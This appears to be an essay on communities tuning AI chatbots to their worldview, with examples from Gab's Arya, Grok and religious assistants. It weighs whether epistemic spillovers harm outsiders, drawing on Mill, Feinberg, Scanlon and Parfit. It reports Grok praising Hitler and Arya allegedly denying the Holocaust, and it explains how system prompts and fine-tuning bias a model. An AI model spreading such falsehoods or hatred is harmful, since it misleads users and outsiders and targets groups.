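# Epistemic spillovers from communities that run belief-reinforcing AI

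## Communities that tune AI to their own worldview

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what users type. The company behind a chatbot decides much about those replies, including their tone, which requests the chatbot refuses, and how it handles questions about abortion or taxes. Since 2023, some religious, political and health communities have started making these decisions themselves. They adjust an existing model until its answers agree with what the community already believes, which makes it a *belief-reinforcing AI*.

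The people who use such a system mostly chose it. But community members also vote, post, advise their relatives and sit on school boards, where they deal with *outsiders*, people who neither belong to the community nor chose to use its AI. An *epistemic spillover* is an effect of a community's AI on what outsiders believe, what they can know, or what they can settle with others. Whether these spillovers harm outsiders, and how large they are likely to be, depends partly on how communities build these systems and which beliefs the systems reinforce.

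### Four ways to tune a model

The easiest way to tune a model is to write a *system prompt*, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message in every conversation. The operator can use it to set a persona, name sources to distrust or dictate a position on a topic, and can change it in minutes. The best-known example is Grok, a general product from Elon Musk's company xAI rather than a community's chatbot, whose system prompt is public. PolitiFact reported that xAI updated the prompt over the July 4 weekend of 2025. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI took it offline temporarily.

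Developers can also change the model itself through further training, or *fine-tuning*. They gather texts the community approves of (sermons, newsletters, model answers in its own voice) and continue the model's training on them, which makes similar replies more likely even without any instruction. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, explained to a newspaper audience how this step shifts a model's politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado trained one model on left-leaning writing and another on right-leaning writing, and found that political quizzes placed LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT where he had intended. Those two models had no community behind them, unlike Enoch, a chatbot from Mike Adams, founder of the alternative-health site Natural News. Adams describes Enoch as trained on a large body of natural-health material and free of the drug industry's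 bias.

A community can also train a model on its members' ratings. The model writes several replies to the same question, members pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this can fail for any group whose outlook differs from the model's default. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One community would like a reply that speaks of faith, another a secular reply about healing taking time. If the model never offers the first kind, the religious members can't choose it, and their ratings can't show that they prefer it. With ordinary sampling, only 15 percent of sets of four candidate replies contained at least one that expressed traditional values. Simply asking a single model to write four replies that represent diverse values raised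 the figure to 60 percent.

The last method leaves the model unchanged but has it compose answers from an approved library or list of sites. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant from the company Longbeard, draws on a library of Church documents and cites them. Truth Search, the assistant on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, is only partly a political equivalent. It relies on Perplexity, a commercial "answer engine" that searches the web. When researchers put two political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Truth Search cited the same handful of conservative outlets every time, often for articles that had little to do with the question. Asked about public money for independent broadcasters, it cited one article on broadcasting and others on topics such as Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. Its answers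 still came out left of centre on both quizzes, so they seem to have come from somewhere other than the conservative articles it cited.

### Arya and the religious assistants

Arya, the model of the far-right social network Gab, is harder to assign to one method, though its origins are fairly clear. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Gab's founder Andrew Torba wrote that every AI system he had tried was skewed towards a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, places this post at the start of a wider far-right belief that AI is biased against the right. Thalen, in *‘Based AI’*, quotes Torba's call for fellow Christians to build an alternative without "hate speech" filters. ("Based" is slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) An image generator came first and the chatbot later. Gab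 sometimes described its aims more mildly. The notes to an episode of Parallel Polis Podcast's *Building Based AI and Redefining the AI Landscape* say the aim is to represent Christian perspectives fairly, not to make AI religious.

Gab has published nothing about how it trained its model, Arya, so outsiders have to infer it from what Arya says, notes Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. Tests of Arya's political leaning have produced conflicting results. Brookings found that it gave conservative answers to almost every question, which placed it in "faith and flag conservative", the most right-wing category of the Pew Research Center's political typology. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. When the questions were repeated, its answers differed on 42.5 percent of them, and it sometimes wrote "agreeStrongly" instead of "strongly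 agree". But when the Washington Post reporter Schaul (2026) put a different set of political questions to Arya in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, it gave a left-leaning argument twelve times more often than a right-leaning one.

Both results may be sound. Brookings used the paid product and made it choose among fixed answers. Schaul used the programming interface with his own system prompt and asked for replies of at most thirty words. If much of Arya's conservatism comes from Gab's written instructions, Schaul's set-up could have removed it and left a fairly ordinary model. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests. Either way, the label on a community's AI is weak evidence of how it will answer, and a forecast of its effects on outsiders needs to start from its actual output.

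Other Christian developers pitch their products less combatively but with a similar rationale. The founder of the platform Testament said on the podcast behind Huey Alert's *The First Christian AI Platform*, "If believers don't help shape this, others will." Gloo, where the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger is executive chair and head of technology, sells churches AI assistants for pastoral work. Muslim and Hindu developers have made chatbots around the Quran and the Bhagavad Gita. Much of what a congregation wants from such a tool is help with a sermon or a prayer, and it is hard to see how that would harm outsiders.

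### Affirming a value, affirming a fact

The statement "We keep the Sabbath" describes how a community lives. An AI that affirms it and helps a member plan a Saturday without cooking has asserted nothing that an outsider could show to be false. "This vaccine causes autism," however, is a claim about children everywhere. Large studies have looked for the link and not found it, and anyone who believes the claim is mistaken, whichever community they belong to. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist whom Schaul interviewed, makes much the same distinction between questions with a factual answer, such as the speed of light, and most political questions, which require a person to combine facts with values.

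Some religious claims are hard to class as either factual claims or values. The claim that God hears prayer is factual in form, but believers and unbelievers share no test that would settle it, so it is more like a value when judging effects on outsiders. That changes if the claim implies something testable, such as that prayer can replace insulin.

In practice, values and factual claims come mixed. Torba wanted an AI that would not "obfuscate and distort historical and Biblical Truth". Gab's Christians can decide for themselves what the Bible teaches, but the murder of six million Jews is a historical fact, and Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* accuses Gab of having trained its AI to deny it. The accusation comes from a campaign group and concerns a training process that Gab keeps private, though some replies from Gab's assistant, Arya,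 have circulated publicly on X. A community that defends such an assistant as an expression of its values has justified only the religious answers, but may treat the historical claims as justified too.

One Grok answer mixed fact and judgment more subtly. According to Brookings, a user asked Grok in July 2025 to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Demographers can determine whether births have fallen below the replacement level, but not whether that outranks every other danger. A reader who sees both claims in one short reply may well mistake the ranking for a statistic.

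Tests of political bias tend to miss this because they sort answers into left and right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a report on Schaul's results, argues that the right-leaning position on some of his topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a chatbot could score as balanced by casting doubt on established facts. A left-wing community could create the same problem with an AI that called every genetically modified food poisonous.

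### Why let communities do it at all

The best evidence in favour of such tuning concerns how poorly a single default suits everyone. Zhang and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to recruit nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was a language model's default. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other ran from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on individual autonomy ("self-expression").

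People's scores varied widely on both scales in every country. When the researchers put the same prompts to 21 leading models in English, nearly all the answers scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of the human scores fell within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both scales. This work led to the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons that people in the same five countries made between replies. Anyone can use it to train a model on preferences that default models leave out.

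So a devout user who finds ChatGPT tone-deaf has a point. But human scores peaked near "balanced", so the typical participant did not want an assistant that strongly favored either pole. The study also measured only which values people like to find in a reply. That gives a community a reason to want an assistant that talks about grief as its members do, but not one that misreports medical trials.

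The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, told Fox News that chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral", and independent tests partly support this complaint. In Schaul's test, 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder puts the figure at 70 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek and 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude, while Google's Gemini presented both sides 93 percent of the time. OpenAI said it could not replicate the result, and Anthropic objected that people don't use its product to get thirty-word answers. Even allowing for these objections, conservatives who want a different assistant have some grounds for their complaint.

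In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a very different political position. They start from Michel Foucault's thesis that power and knowledge sustain each other. They argue that only rich institutions can train large models. When these institutions train a model to be "helpful" and "harmless", they decide which of the many views in its data it will reproduce or suppress, which narrows its range towards the preferences of a small group. The views that survive become normal, and this strengthens the institutions that picked them. In their account, consulting the public does little to change this because the people consulted have no say over the final model. After Anthropic gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans, it adopted only one of those principles in its later models. Peter and Devlin would therefore let particular communities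 shape models for particular uses.

They have under-represented groups in mind and would hardly welcome Gab as an ally. But Torba also complained in 2023 that a few Silicon Valley firms control the distribution of information. If communities should have their own AI because central control is unjust, excluding him requires some further test. Asking who is marginalised will not settle much, since Gab's users believe they are marginalised.

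Demand for AI tuned to a community's worldview is less certain than supporters of tuning assume. Brookings cites research in which users preferred models that share their beliefs. But when Hall and his colleagues asked 10,000 Americans to judge AI answers to political questions, people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party. That was a national sample, so the finding may not apply to people who choose a belief-reinforcing AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Hall wondering whether it is good or bad if the AI someone picks for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

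In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of control that would let users personalize a model within limits. The first tier consists of restrictions that nobody may switch off, such as those the law imposes. In the second, the provider sets its own rules, and in the third, users can shape the model as they like within the limits of the first two. They wrote with individuals in mind, and a community fits oddly into the scheme because it is a user when it buys access from a large company and a provider when it serves its own members. Sometimes no provider can enforce the second tier, as with Avertry's *BibleAI*, a model that anyone can download and run on a home computer.

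### Bubbles, chambers and three candidate harms

Three terms for closed information environments are often used as synonyms. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished two of them. Members of an *epistemic bubble* don't hear other views because those views are left out, perhaps just through their choice of friends, while members of an *echo chamber* have learned to distrust outside sources. Hearing a contrary view can therefore burst a bubble, whose members only lacked the information, but in an echo chamber it may confirm members' belief that the outside world is hostile. The third term, *filter bubble*, comes from Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). It refers to the narrower range of information people see, often without knowing it, when search engines and social networks automatically personalise content by guessing what each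 user wants.

A belief-reinforcing AI can contribute to an epistemic bubble, a filter bubble or an echo chamber. An assistant that reads only approved sources creates an epistemic bubble, at least for members who ask nothing else. One that remembers each user's preferences and adapts to them adds a filter bubble. Gab does not keep its users from other views. The app-store page for Gab AI advertises access to GPT, Claude and Gemini, and one reviewer recommends them to anyone who wants a left-leaning conversation. If Gab's users are closed off from other views, it is because of what they have heard about those models. Another reviewer calls them "woke", and Torba describes his podcast's ideal as a society outside "the control of corrupt institutions". Such language is typical of an echo chamber, but finding out how many people are actually in one would require measurement.

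These communities could harm people outside them in three ways. The first is by spreading *misinformation* beyond the group, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. For example, a member might repeat a false claim the assistant made about a vaccine, and a neighbour might believe it. The second is *polarization*, in which the positions of different groups move apart or the groups come to dislike and distrust one another more. An AI could cause this by affirming only a group's values, even if it never said anything false. The third is the loss of *shared factual ground*, the facts and ways of settling factual disputes that people on different sides accept and know the others accept. For example, a town council voting on fluoride in the water has lost this ground if half its members trust one assistant, half trust another, and neither half accepts the other's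 answer as evidence.

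## What makes an effect on outsiders a harm

If a neighbour comes to believe a false claim made by a community's AI, whether the community has harmed them depends on what counts as a harm. Most discussions of that question start with John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may limit an adult's liberty against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Philosophers call this the *harm principle*. Under this principle, if a community's AI misleads only the adults who chose to use it, outsiders may argue with them but not coerce them.

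Mill extended the same freedom to groups. Adults may join together for any purpose, provided that it doesn't harm others and that nobody has forced or deceived them. A congregation that openly runs an assistant built on its creed meets the second condition. A group that tells its members such an assistant is neutral may not, though the people it deceives are members rather than outsiders.

Mill never defined harm exactly, but he marked some of its limits. He thought a definite risk of damage was enough, so a drunk driver can't plead that the road happened to be empty. Winning a competitive examination leaves the other candidates worse off, but Mill thought they had no right to protection from that unless the winner cheated.

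In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harming someone more exactly, as setting back their interests and wronging them in doing so. A person's interests are the things they have a stake in, such as their health, income, reputation and ability to run their own life. Setting back an interest means leaving it worse off than it would be under some baseline. Wronging someone means violating their rights without justification or excuse. A hailstorm that flattens a farmer's wheat sets back the farmer's interests, but it does not harm the farmer in Feinberg's sense because it wrongs nobody. A trespasser who crosses the field without damaging the wheat does not harm the farmer either, because the trespass violates the farmer's rights without setting back their interests.

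This definition excludes several things that outsiders may dislike about a community's AI. An atheist may be disgusted to learn that a nearby church has a chatbot that teaches Genesis as history. Feinberg called this offence and treated it in a separate book, under a separate principle, because an unpleasant state of mind usually passes without affecting the person's interests. Disagreement is even further from harm. If a vegan group's bot calls eating meat wrong, it contradicts meat-eaters, but nobody is entitled to other people's agreement.

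Outsiders can lose a benefit without being harmed. Suppose a retired pharmacist has for years answered her neighbours' questions about medicines for free. She joins a natural-health group and starts referring every question to its chatbot instead of answering. Her neighbours now know less, but she never owed them the advice. If instead she passes off the chatbot's answers as her own professional judgment, she wrongs them, because they are relying on care she no longer takes.

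### Four premises

The argument that a community's AI harms outsiders needs four premises.

1. *Interest:* outsiders have an interest that others can set back.
2. *Setback:* the community's AI leaves that interest worse off than it would be under a stated baseline.
3. *Wrong:* the outsiders have a claim against being set back in this way, and have not consented to it.
4. *Attribution:* the community is at least partly responsible, along with any member who repeated a claim or acted on it.

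The community has harmed outsiders if and only if all four conditions hold. An effect that doesn't meet all four may still be real and regrettable.

The interest premise is easy to grant when someone's health or money is at stake. Campbell (2026), in *Social-Media Companies Have a Duty to Remove Misinformation*, argues that people also have a stake in democratic institutions and in the quality of the information around them. He imagines a candidate who persuades voters that climate change is a hoax. Some of these voters badly want future generations to inherit a healthy planet, but their votes lead to policies that frustrate that wish. Campbell is concerned with the voters who were fooled, but those who never believed the candidate have to live under the same policies. He also thinks that having to be constantly vigilant in a polluted information environment is exhausting, and that this is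 a harm in itself. It may be, but the burden on any one person is small, and it is not obvious who has wronged them.

That makes the wrong premise harder to establish than the interest premise. Most people who run a belief-reinforcing AI presumably believe what it says. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) puts a lot of weight on sincere belief in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. He argues that defamation, perjury, misleading advertising and deliberate disinformation all undermine the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. He objects to treating honest error the same way, since everyone is "groping forward" on difficult topics and will get many things wrong.

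Sincerity doesn't excuse carelessness, though. A community that lets its assistant give answers about drug doses that nobody has checked is risking other people's health. The risk is mostly to members. Outsiders have a complaint of their own only if the community could have foreseen that the answers would reach them, which is likely when it encourages members to share what the assistant tells them.

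### Worse off than what?

Suppose a natural-health group's chatbot wrongly says that raw honey is a safe cough remedy for babies. Honey can cause botulism in children under one. A member repeats the advice to a neighbour who has a six-month-old, and the neighbour believes it. This seems plainly to set back her interest in knowing how to look after her child, but that judgment depends on what we compare her situation with.

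Whether the effect on the neighbour is a harm depends on what the member would have done with her question if the chatbot hadn't existed. If she had asked a general chatbot, she would probably have heard about botulism and might have warned her neighbour. Without any AI, she might never have raised the subject. But she might also have looked in the group's newsletter, which has recommended honey at every age for twenty years, and then the neighbour would have heard the same thing anyway.

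The number of errors attributed to the group's chatbot can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose, as an invented example, that members using the chatbot give outsiders 100 pieces of advice about babies in a year, and 30 are wrong. If members had put the same questions to a general chatbot, 5 would have been wrong. If they had used the newsletter, 28 would have been wrong. With no AI, they would mostly have kept quiet and given 10 pieces of wrong advice. The group's chatbot therefore adds 25 pieces of wrong advice compared with the general chatbot, 2 compared with the newsletter, and 20 compared with no AI.

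Critics of a community will tend to prefer the general chatbot as a baseline, and its defenders will tend to prefer the newsletter. On Feinberg's account, a setback is usually measured against what would otherwise have happened, so the choice of baseline is a factual matter and will differ between communities. The reviewer who called the big companies' models "woke" on Gab AI's app-store page would probably not have asked ChatGPT instead, but a churchgoer who used ChatGPT for everything until her congregation launched its own assistant very likely would have. The right baseline can also change over time. If a general chatbot gives good factual answers, then as more people get used to asking it, a community that diverts them to a worse one sets outsiders back further than it would have a few years earlier.

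Comparing the AI instead with what the community *ought* to have provided assumes that the community owed outsiders something better, which the premise about wrongdoing is supposed to establish.

Evidence of harm often comes without a baseline. Cohen-Almagor (2019), in *Racism and hate speech*, cites the Southern Poverty Law Center's estimate that users of one racist website, Stormfront, murdered nearly 100 people between 2009 and 2014. The victims were harmed, but how much of that harm the website caused depends on how many of the killers sought out such a site because they were already violent. The baseline also matters in experiments on AI, where comparing a partisan chatbot with a neutral one measures a different setback from comparing it with no chatbot.

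### Harm that passes through someone's judgment

The chatbot's advice about honey can harm the neighbour's baby only if the member believes the chatbot and the neighbour believes the member. This is a *mediated harm*, one that reaches its victim through another person's belief or choice. Most harms from epistemic spillovers will be mediated. One objection to the attribution premise is that responsibility stops with the last person who made up their own mind.

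The best-known version is what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon called the Millian principle, which he proposed in *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972). It holds that two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on speech. The first is coming to hold a false belief because of what someone said. The second is the harm that follows when speech leads people to believe that a harmful act is worth doing, and they do it. The mother's false belief about honey is a harm of the first kind. If the baby falls ill because she acts on that belief, the illness is a harm of the second kind.

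Scanlon argued, roughly, that a state has only the powers that citizens could grant it while still regarding themselves as autonomous. In his account, autonomous people see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They know that they make mistakes and will never have all the information they need. But they could not let the state protect them from error by controlling what others may say to them, since that would hand over the judgment that makes them autonomous. The state could still punish harmful acts and regulate the time and place of speech.

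Scanlon also held that someone who acts on a reason they got from another person has judged that reason for themselves, and that this judgment supersedes the speaker's contribution. He contrasted the speaker with an accomplice who gives a robber the key to the bank or the combination of the safe. For similar reasons, he did not want to protect publishing a recipe for homemade nerve gas.

Scanlon's principle counts less against attributing a mediated harm to a community than it first seems to. It restricts which reasons a state may give for a law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* classes it as that kind of constraint rather than as an individual right. It does not settle who caused a harm. Scanlon himself calls the excluded effects "harms", so one can accept the principle and still hold that a community's AI harmed the mother and her baby.

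The claim about superseding is more directly relevant, but it is doubtful. Teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether someone who advises a robbery is less responsible than the getaway driver. Defamation is another difficulty for the claim. If a group's chatbot tells members that a named local doctor poisons her patients, and her practice empties, the damage comes entirely through patients believing the lie and deciding for themselves to leave. Hardly anyone would say that the source of the lie therefore had no part in it.

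Another problem is that the appeal to autonomy fits some victims better than others. It makes some sense to tell the mother that she was free to check the advice, but her baby never heard the advice or weighed any reasons.

Scanlon gave up his 1972 position in his 1979 essay *Freedom of expression and categories of expression*, which weighs interests instead. As Godfrey-Smith recounts, Scanlon had come to see that the Millian principle was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising or a ban on cigarette advertising on television, and that it was too permissive about libel. Scanlon also asked why society should bear "unlimited costs" for free expression just because the costs were of these particular kinds. Cohen-Almagor, who corresponded with Scanlon about the change, describes the mistake as using autonomy as a filter, which excluded too many considerations before anyone had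 weighed them.

In the revised view, freedom of expression is a set of limits on government that protect important interests while placing a tolerable burden on others. Scanlon listed the interests again in 2011. Participants want the means to speak, for political and many other purposes. Audiences want access to information and opinion. Third parties want to live in a society with healthy politics and a vibrant culture, where others can speak and listen freely. An outsider to a community that runs its own AI is a third party to what the AI tells members, and sometimes the audience of a member who repeats it. The third-party interest can count for the community as well as against it, since outsiders also benefit from living where congregations and vegans can say what they think.

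Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, called his earlier appeal to autonomy "implausibly broad", but still held that governments may not restrict political speech on the ground that it will give citizens false beliefs about important political questions. People have an important interest in making up their own minds on such questions, and a government with that power would threaten it. False advertising is different if regulating it poses no such threat. In 1979 he had drawn a similar contrast between advertising and religious claims, partly because governments are more partisan about religion and politics than about competition between firms. Scanlon's argument is a serious one here because belief-reinforcing AI deals largely in religious and political claims, but it concerns what a government may do about a harm rather than whether there is one.

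Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. He would keep the special status of making up one's own mind but drop the Kantian theory of agency behind it, and he would apply that status to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws. He admits, though, that without the Kantian theory it is hard to resist weighing autonomy against other goods. Even his version concerns the grounds for interfering with speech, so the mediation objection reduces a community's responsibility for a harm without removing it. That responsibility should be greater when the AI gives an instruction that people will simply follow, such as a dose or a recipe, than when it offers an argument they can think over.

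### When each community adds very little

A second objection to attribution is that if no single community makes a noticeable difference, it is hard to see how any of them has harmed anyone. Campbell says that even a post giving the wrong birth year for Taylor Swift worsens the information environment. Perhaps a million such posts would, but it is hard to find anyone whose interests one such post sets back. The same may be true of a small community's AI.

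Derek Parfit discussed the general problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together the presses leave the victims in agony, but each torturer can truthfully say that no victim noticed what he did. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

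This works well for Parfit's torturers because they all do the same thing to the same victims. It is less clear that communities with their own AI form such a set. A creationist congregation and a vegan group spread different claims, often to different people, and neither would accept that it shares a project of degrading what the public knows. Several anti-vaccine groups in one town look much more like the torturers.

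Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that each contribution matters, at least in expectation. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. A community's AI could affect outsiders in the same way. Suppose a town will close its school vaccination clinic once it receives 1,000 letters of complaint, and one group's chatbot leads its members to write 50. If the number of letters from everyone else is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, there is a 5 percent chance that the group's letters will close the clinic. The expected harm is then 5 percent of the harm of losing the clinic, the same percentage as the group's share of the letters needed.

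But that result depends on not knowing how many other letters there are. If the town gets about 100 a year and throws them away each December, the group's 50 have almost no chance of making a difference. In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky raised the deeper problem that some collective harms may have no trigger at all. A town can lose trust in its health officials without any one rumour turning trust into distrust, just as no single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald. Nefsky later argued, in *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), that an act can still help bring about an outcome in such cases. The outcome must still be open when the person acts, and the act must not be superfluous. On this view, a community can share responsibility for a loss of trust even if the loss would have been just as great without its contribution.

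Feinberg was more cautious. A single factory's smoke may do no damage by itself, and he thought that whether its emissions are wrongful depends on a scheme that divides permitted emissions among polluters. No such scheme exists for false claims, and it is hard to imagine one that a free society would accept. The smallest communities therefore have a reasonable defence, at least for harms that build up across a whole society.

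The defence doesn't cover what happens inside one community. Parfit's torturers made a thousand separate decisions, but when a natural-health group writes into its system prompt that honey is safe at any age, that one decision affects the answer to every member who asks. If 500 members each pass the advice to one neighbour, the group can't divide its responsibility by 500.

### False beliefs that harm nobody

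In *Epistemic obligations and free speech*, Boyd Millar (2024) argues that people have *epistemic obligations*, duties that concern believing well, in addition to their moral ones. By this standard, a false belief is a bad outcome even if nobody suffers from it, so his argument does not rely on harm. He limits it to claims that publicly available evidence shows to be false, of the sort on which professional fact-checkers widely agree, which would exclude the claim that God hears prayer.

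Millar first argues, from psychological experiments, that Mill was too optimistic in thinking people gain a livelier grasp of the truth when they see it collide with error. Henkel and Mattson (2011) found that people who read a statement three times over two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70 percent of the time, even though they had been warned beforehand that its source was unreliable. Corrections help only partly, and Porter and Wood (2019) found that in many cases the benefit was no longer detectable after three days. Millar concludes that everyone is obliged to avoid sources that regularly dispense misinformation, unless they have a special reason to consult them.

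In practice this would mean giving up search engines and social media for most purposes, which is more than anyone can reasonably expect of people with limited time and money. Millar uses a principle about shared obligations. If a child loses a treasured object in an enormous field, no passer-by has to search the whole field alone, but dozens of passers-by who could each easily search a small patch have an obligation to do it together. Likewise, citizens who can't avoid misinformation alone can easily sign petitions and vote for measures that reduce it, so they share an obligation to do so.

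Millar's obligation falls on people who encounter misinformation, first as readers and then as citizens, so it does not apply directly to a community's AI that spreads falsehood. He does suggest that there may be a duty not to cause epistemic harm, but he uses it to explain why people should protect their own beliefs. Extending that duty to other people's beliefs would require explaining why a congregation owes outsiders true beliefs. This again depends on whether the outsider has a claim, so the extended duty would need the premise that the outsider is wronged, just as the harm argument does.

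Even for restrictions on misinformation, Millar's argument supports restricting a community's AI less strongly than restricting Google or Facebook. Outsiders can avoid a congregation's chatbot by not opening it, and Millar holds only that restricting such easily avoided sources is epistemically permissible. His stronger conclusion would apply if the chatbot's false claims began to circulate on the large platforms, but it would then apply to the platforms, not the chatbot.

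### Three communities

Suppose a creationist congregation has an assistant that helps members prepare Bible classes and tells them the Earth is about 6,000 years old. Geologists put its age at about 4.5 billion years. When members use the assistant only among themselves, they don't harm any outsider's interests, even if a geologist next door objects. But if a member who sits on the school board uses it to write a proposal to drop evolution from biology lessons, and the board passes it four to three, pupils from other families lose teaching that they have an interest in and, in a public school, a fair claim to.

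The setback premise is the weak one here, because the member might well have written much the same proposal without the assistant. American creationists have campaigned against the teaching of evolution for a century, and she could have drawn on their books, lectures and pamphlets. If she had no such materials and the assistant made the difference, the argument is much stronger. The member and the three colleagues who voted with her carry most of the responsibility. The congregation's share is small if it built the assistant as a study aid, and larger if it built it to help with such campaigns.

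The vegan group's bot gives recipes and discusses the ethics of eating animals. When it argues that slaughter is wrong, meat-eaters may take offence and the local butcher may lose customers, but he was never entitled to their custom. Its nutritional claims, however, can harm outsiders. Suppose the bot tells members that spirulina, an edible blue-green alga, supplies all the vitamin B12 they need, when most of the B12 in spirulina is in a form the human body can't use. A member passes this on to her sister, who has given up meat and dairy but never joined the group, and the sister stops taking her B12 supplement.

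The sister has an interest in her health, and a general chatbot would probably have told her to keep taking the supplement. The group could have found the mistake by checking any standard dietary guideline, so it can't easily claim the mistake was an honest one. The sister followed a practical instruction, as people do with recipes, rather than weighing an argument. All four premises could hold here, though the claim about spirulina circulated among vegans long before chatbots, and she might have picked it up from a cookbook. The group's politics and good intentions don't change this.

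The flat-earth club keeps its chatbot private, and members use it to rehearse replies to photographs taken from orbit. By Millar's standard they are doing badly, since they keep returning to a source that repeats a demonstrable falsehood they already believe. Harm to outsiders is much harder to find. Campbell observes that flat-earthers can become so absorbed in such theories that they grow estranged from people in their lives. He counts this as a harm to the believers, but the people they leave behind also lose something. A sister whose brother stops visiting suffers a real loss, but she has no claim to his company, since adults may generally choose whom they see. A young son whose father withdraws does have a claim to his father's care. The club would share responsibility for the father's withdrawal only if its chatbot had drawn him further into the theory than the club's meetings and videos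 already had.

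## Injuries to outsiders when members act on false beliefs

A false belief can injure outsiders even if it never spreads beyond the group, because members act on it. A parent who thinks the measles vaccine is dangerous may never say so outside her church, but her unvaccinated child can infect other people's babies in a waiting room. The interest at stake, health, is easy to identify, but it is harder to show that a source people chose for themselves changed their conduct enough to hurt others.

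The best evidence on this comes from television. Viewers of Fox News, an American cable network with a mostly conservative audience, chose it, and many trust its opinion shows on matters of fact, though Fox is not an AI and its viewers are a looser group than a congregation. In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) offered about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC a gift card for guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a certain date. Each could first watch one clip from either a straight news programme or an opinion show. About 75 percent of the Fox viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion show, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

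### Two hosts and one virus

Fox's two biggest opinion shows, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*, ran back to back and had covered much the same topics in much the same way during 2019. But for about six weeks in early 2020, their similar audiences heard opposite accounts of the danger of COVID-19. Carlson warned from late January that the virus was a serious threat. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March he too was treating it as serious.

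Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over about when they had started taking precautions. Hannity's viewers reported starting four to five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. The respondents gave these dates from memory, and people who didn't want to worry about the virus may already have preferred Hannity.

To get around this, the researchers studied deaths in about 3,100 counties and used the television schedule as a reason to watch Hannity that was unrelated to his message. Hannity came on an hour after Carlson, and places differ in how many people have a television on at that hour. Where Fox is popular, more of those people watch Hannity. The researchers therefore predicted each area's Hannity audience by multiplying the share of households watching other channels during his hour by Fox's share of viewing outside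 the two shows. They controlled for each figure separately, so that neither a preference for late television nor a preference for Fox could produce the result by itself.

Another version of the method used differences in sunset time between cities. On February 1, 2020, the sun set at 6:05 p.m. in Louisville and 5:19 p.m. in Philadelphia, which share a time zone. Television viewing peaks about two and a half hours after dark, so more people in Louisville were probably watching television when Hannity began at 9 p.m.

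The researchers estimated that one *standard deviation* more viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson caused 26 percent more COVID-19 deaths by March 28 and 38 percent more by April 4. A standard deviation is a unit of spread, and in many populations about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. The gap between the two shows' coverage was widest in mid-February, the gap in precautions peaked around the start of March, and the effect on deaths followed the effect on cases by two to three weeks. This sequence supports a causal reading because a fixed difference between Hannity counties and Carlson counties would not explain it.

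The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for many county characteristics but did not use the timetable, gave 4 percent more deaths by March 28, compared with 26 percent in the timetable-based estimate. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the lower figure as a plausible lower bound. The larger estimate also shrank when they included only counties that already had a case. Viewers whom the timetable steered towards Hannity may also have changed what else they watched on Fox, in which case the two shows would not account for the whole effect. Two other studies examined Fox as a whole, and only one found a significant effect on deaths.

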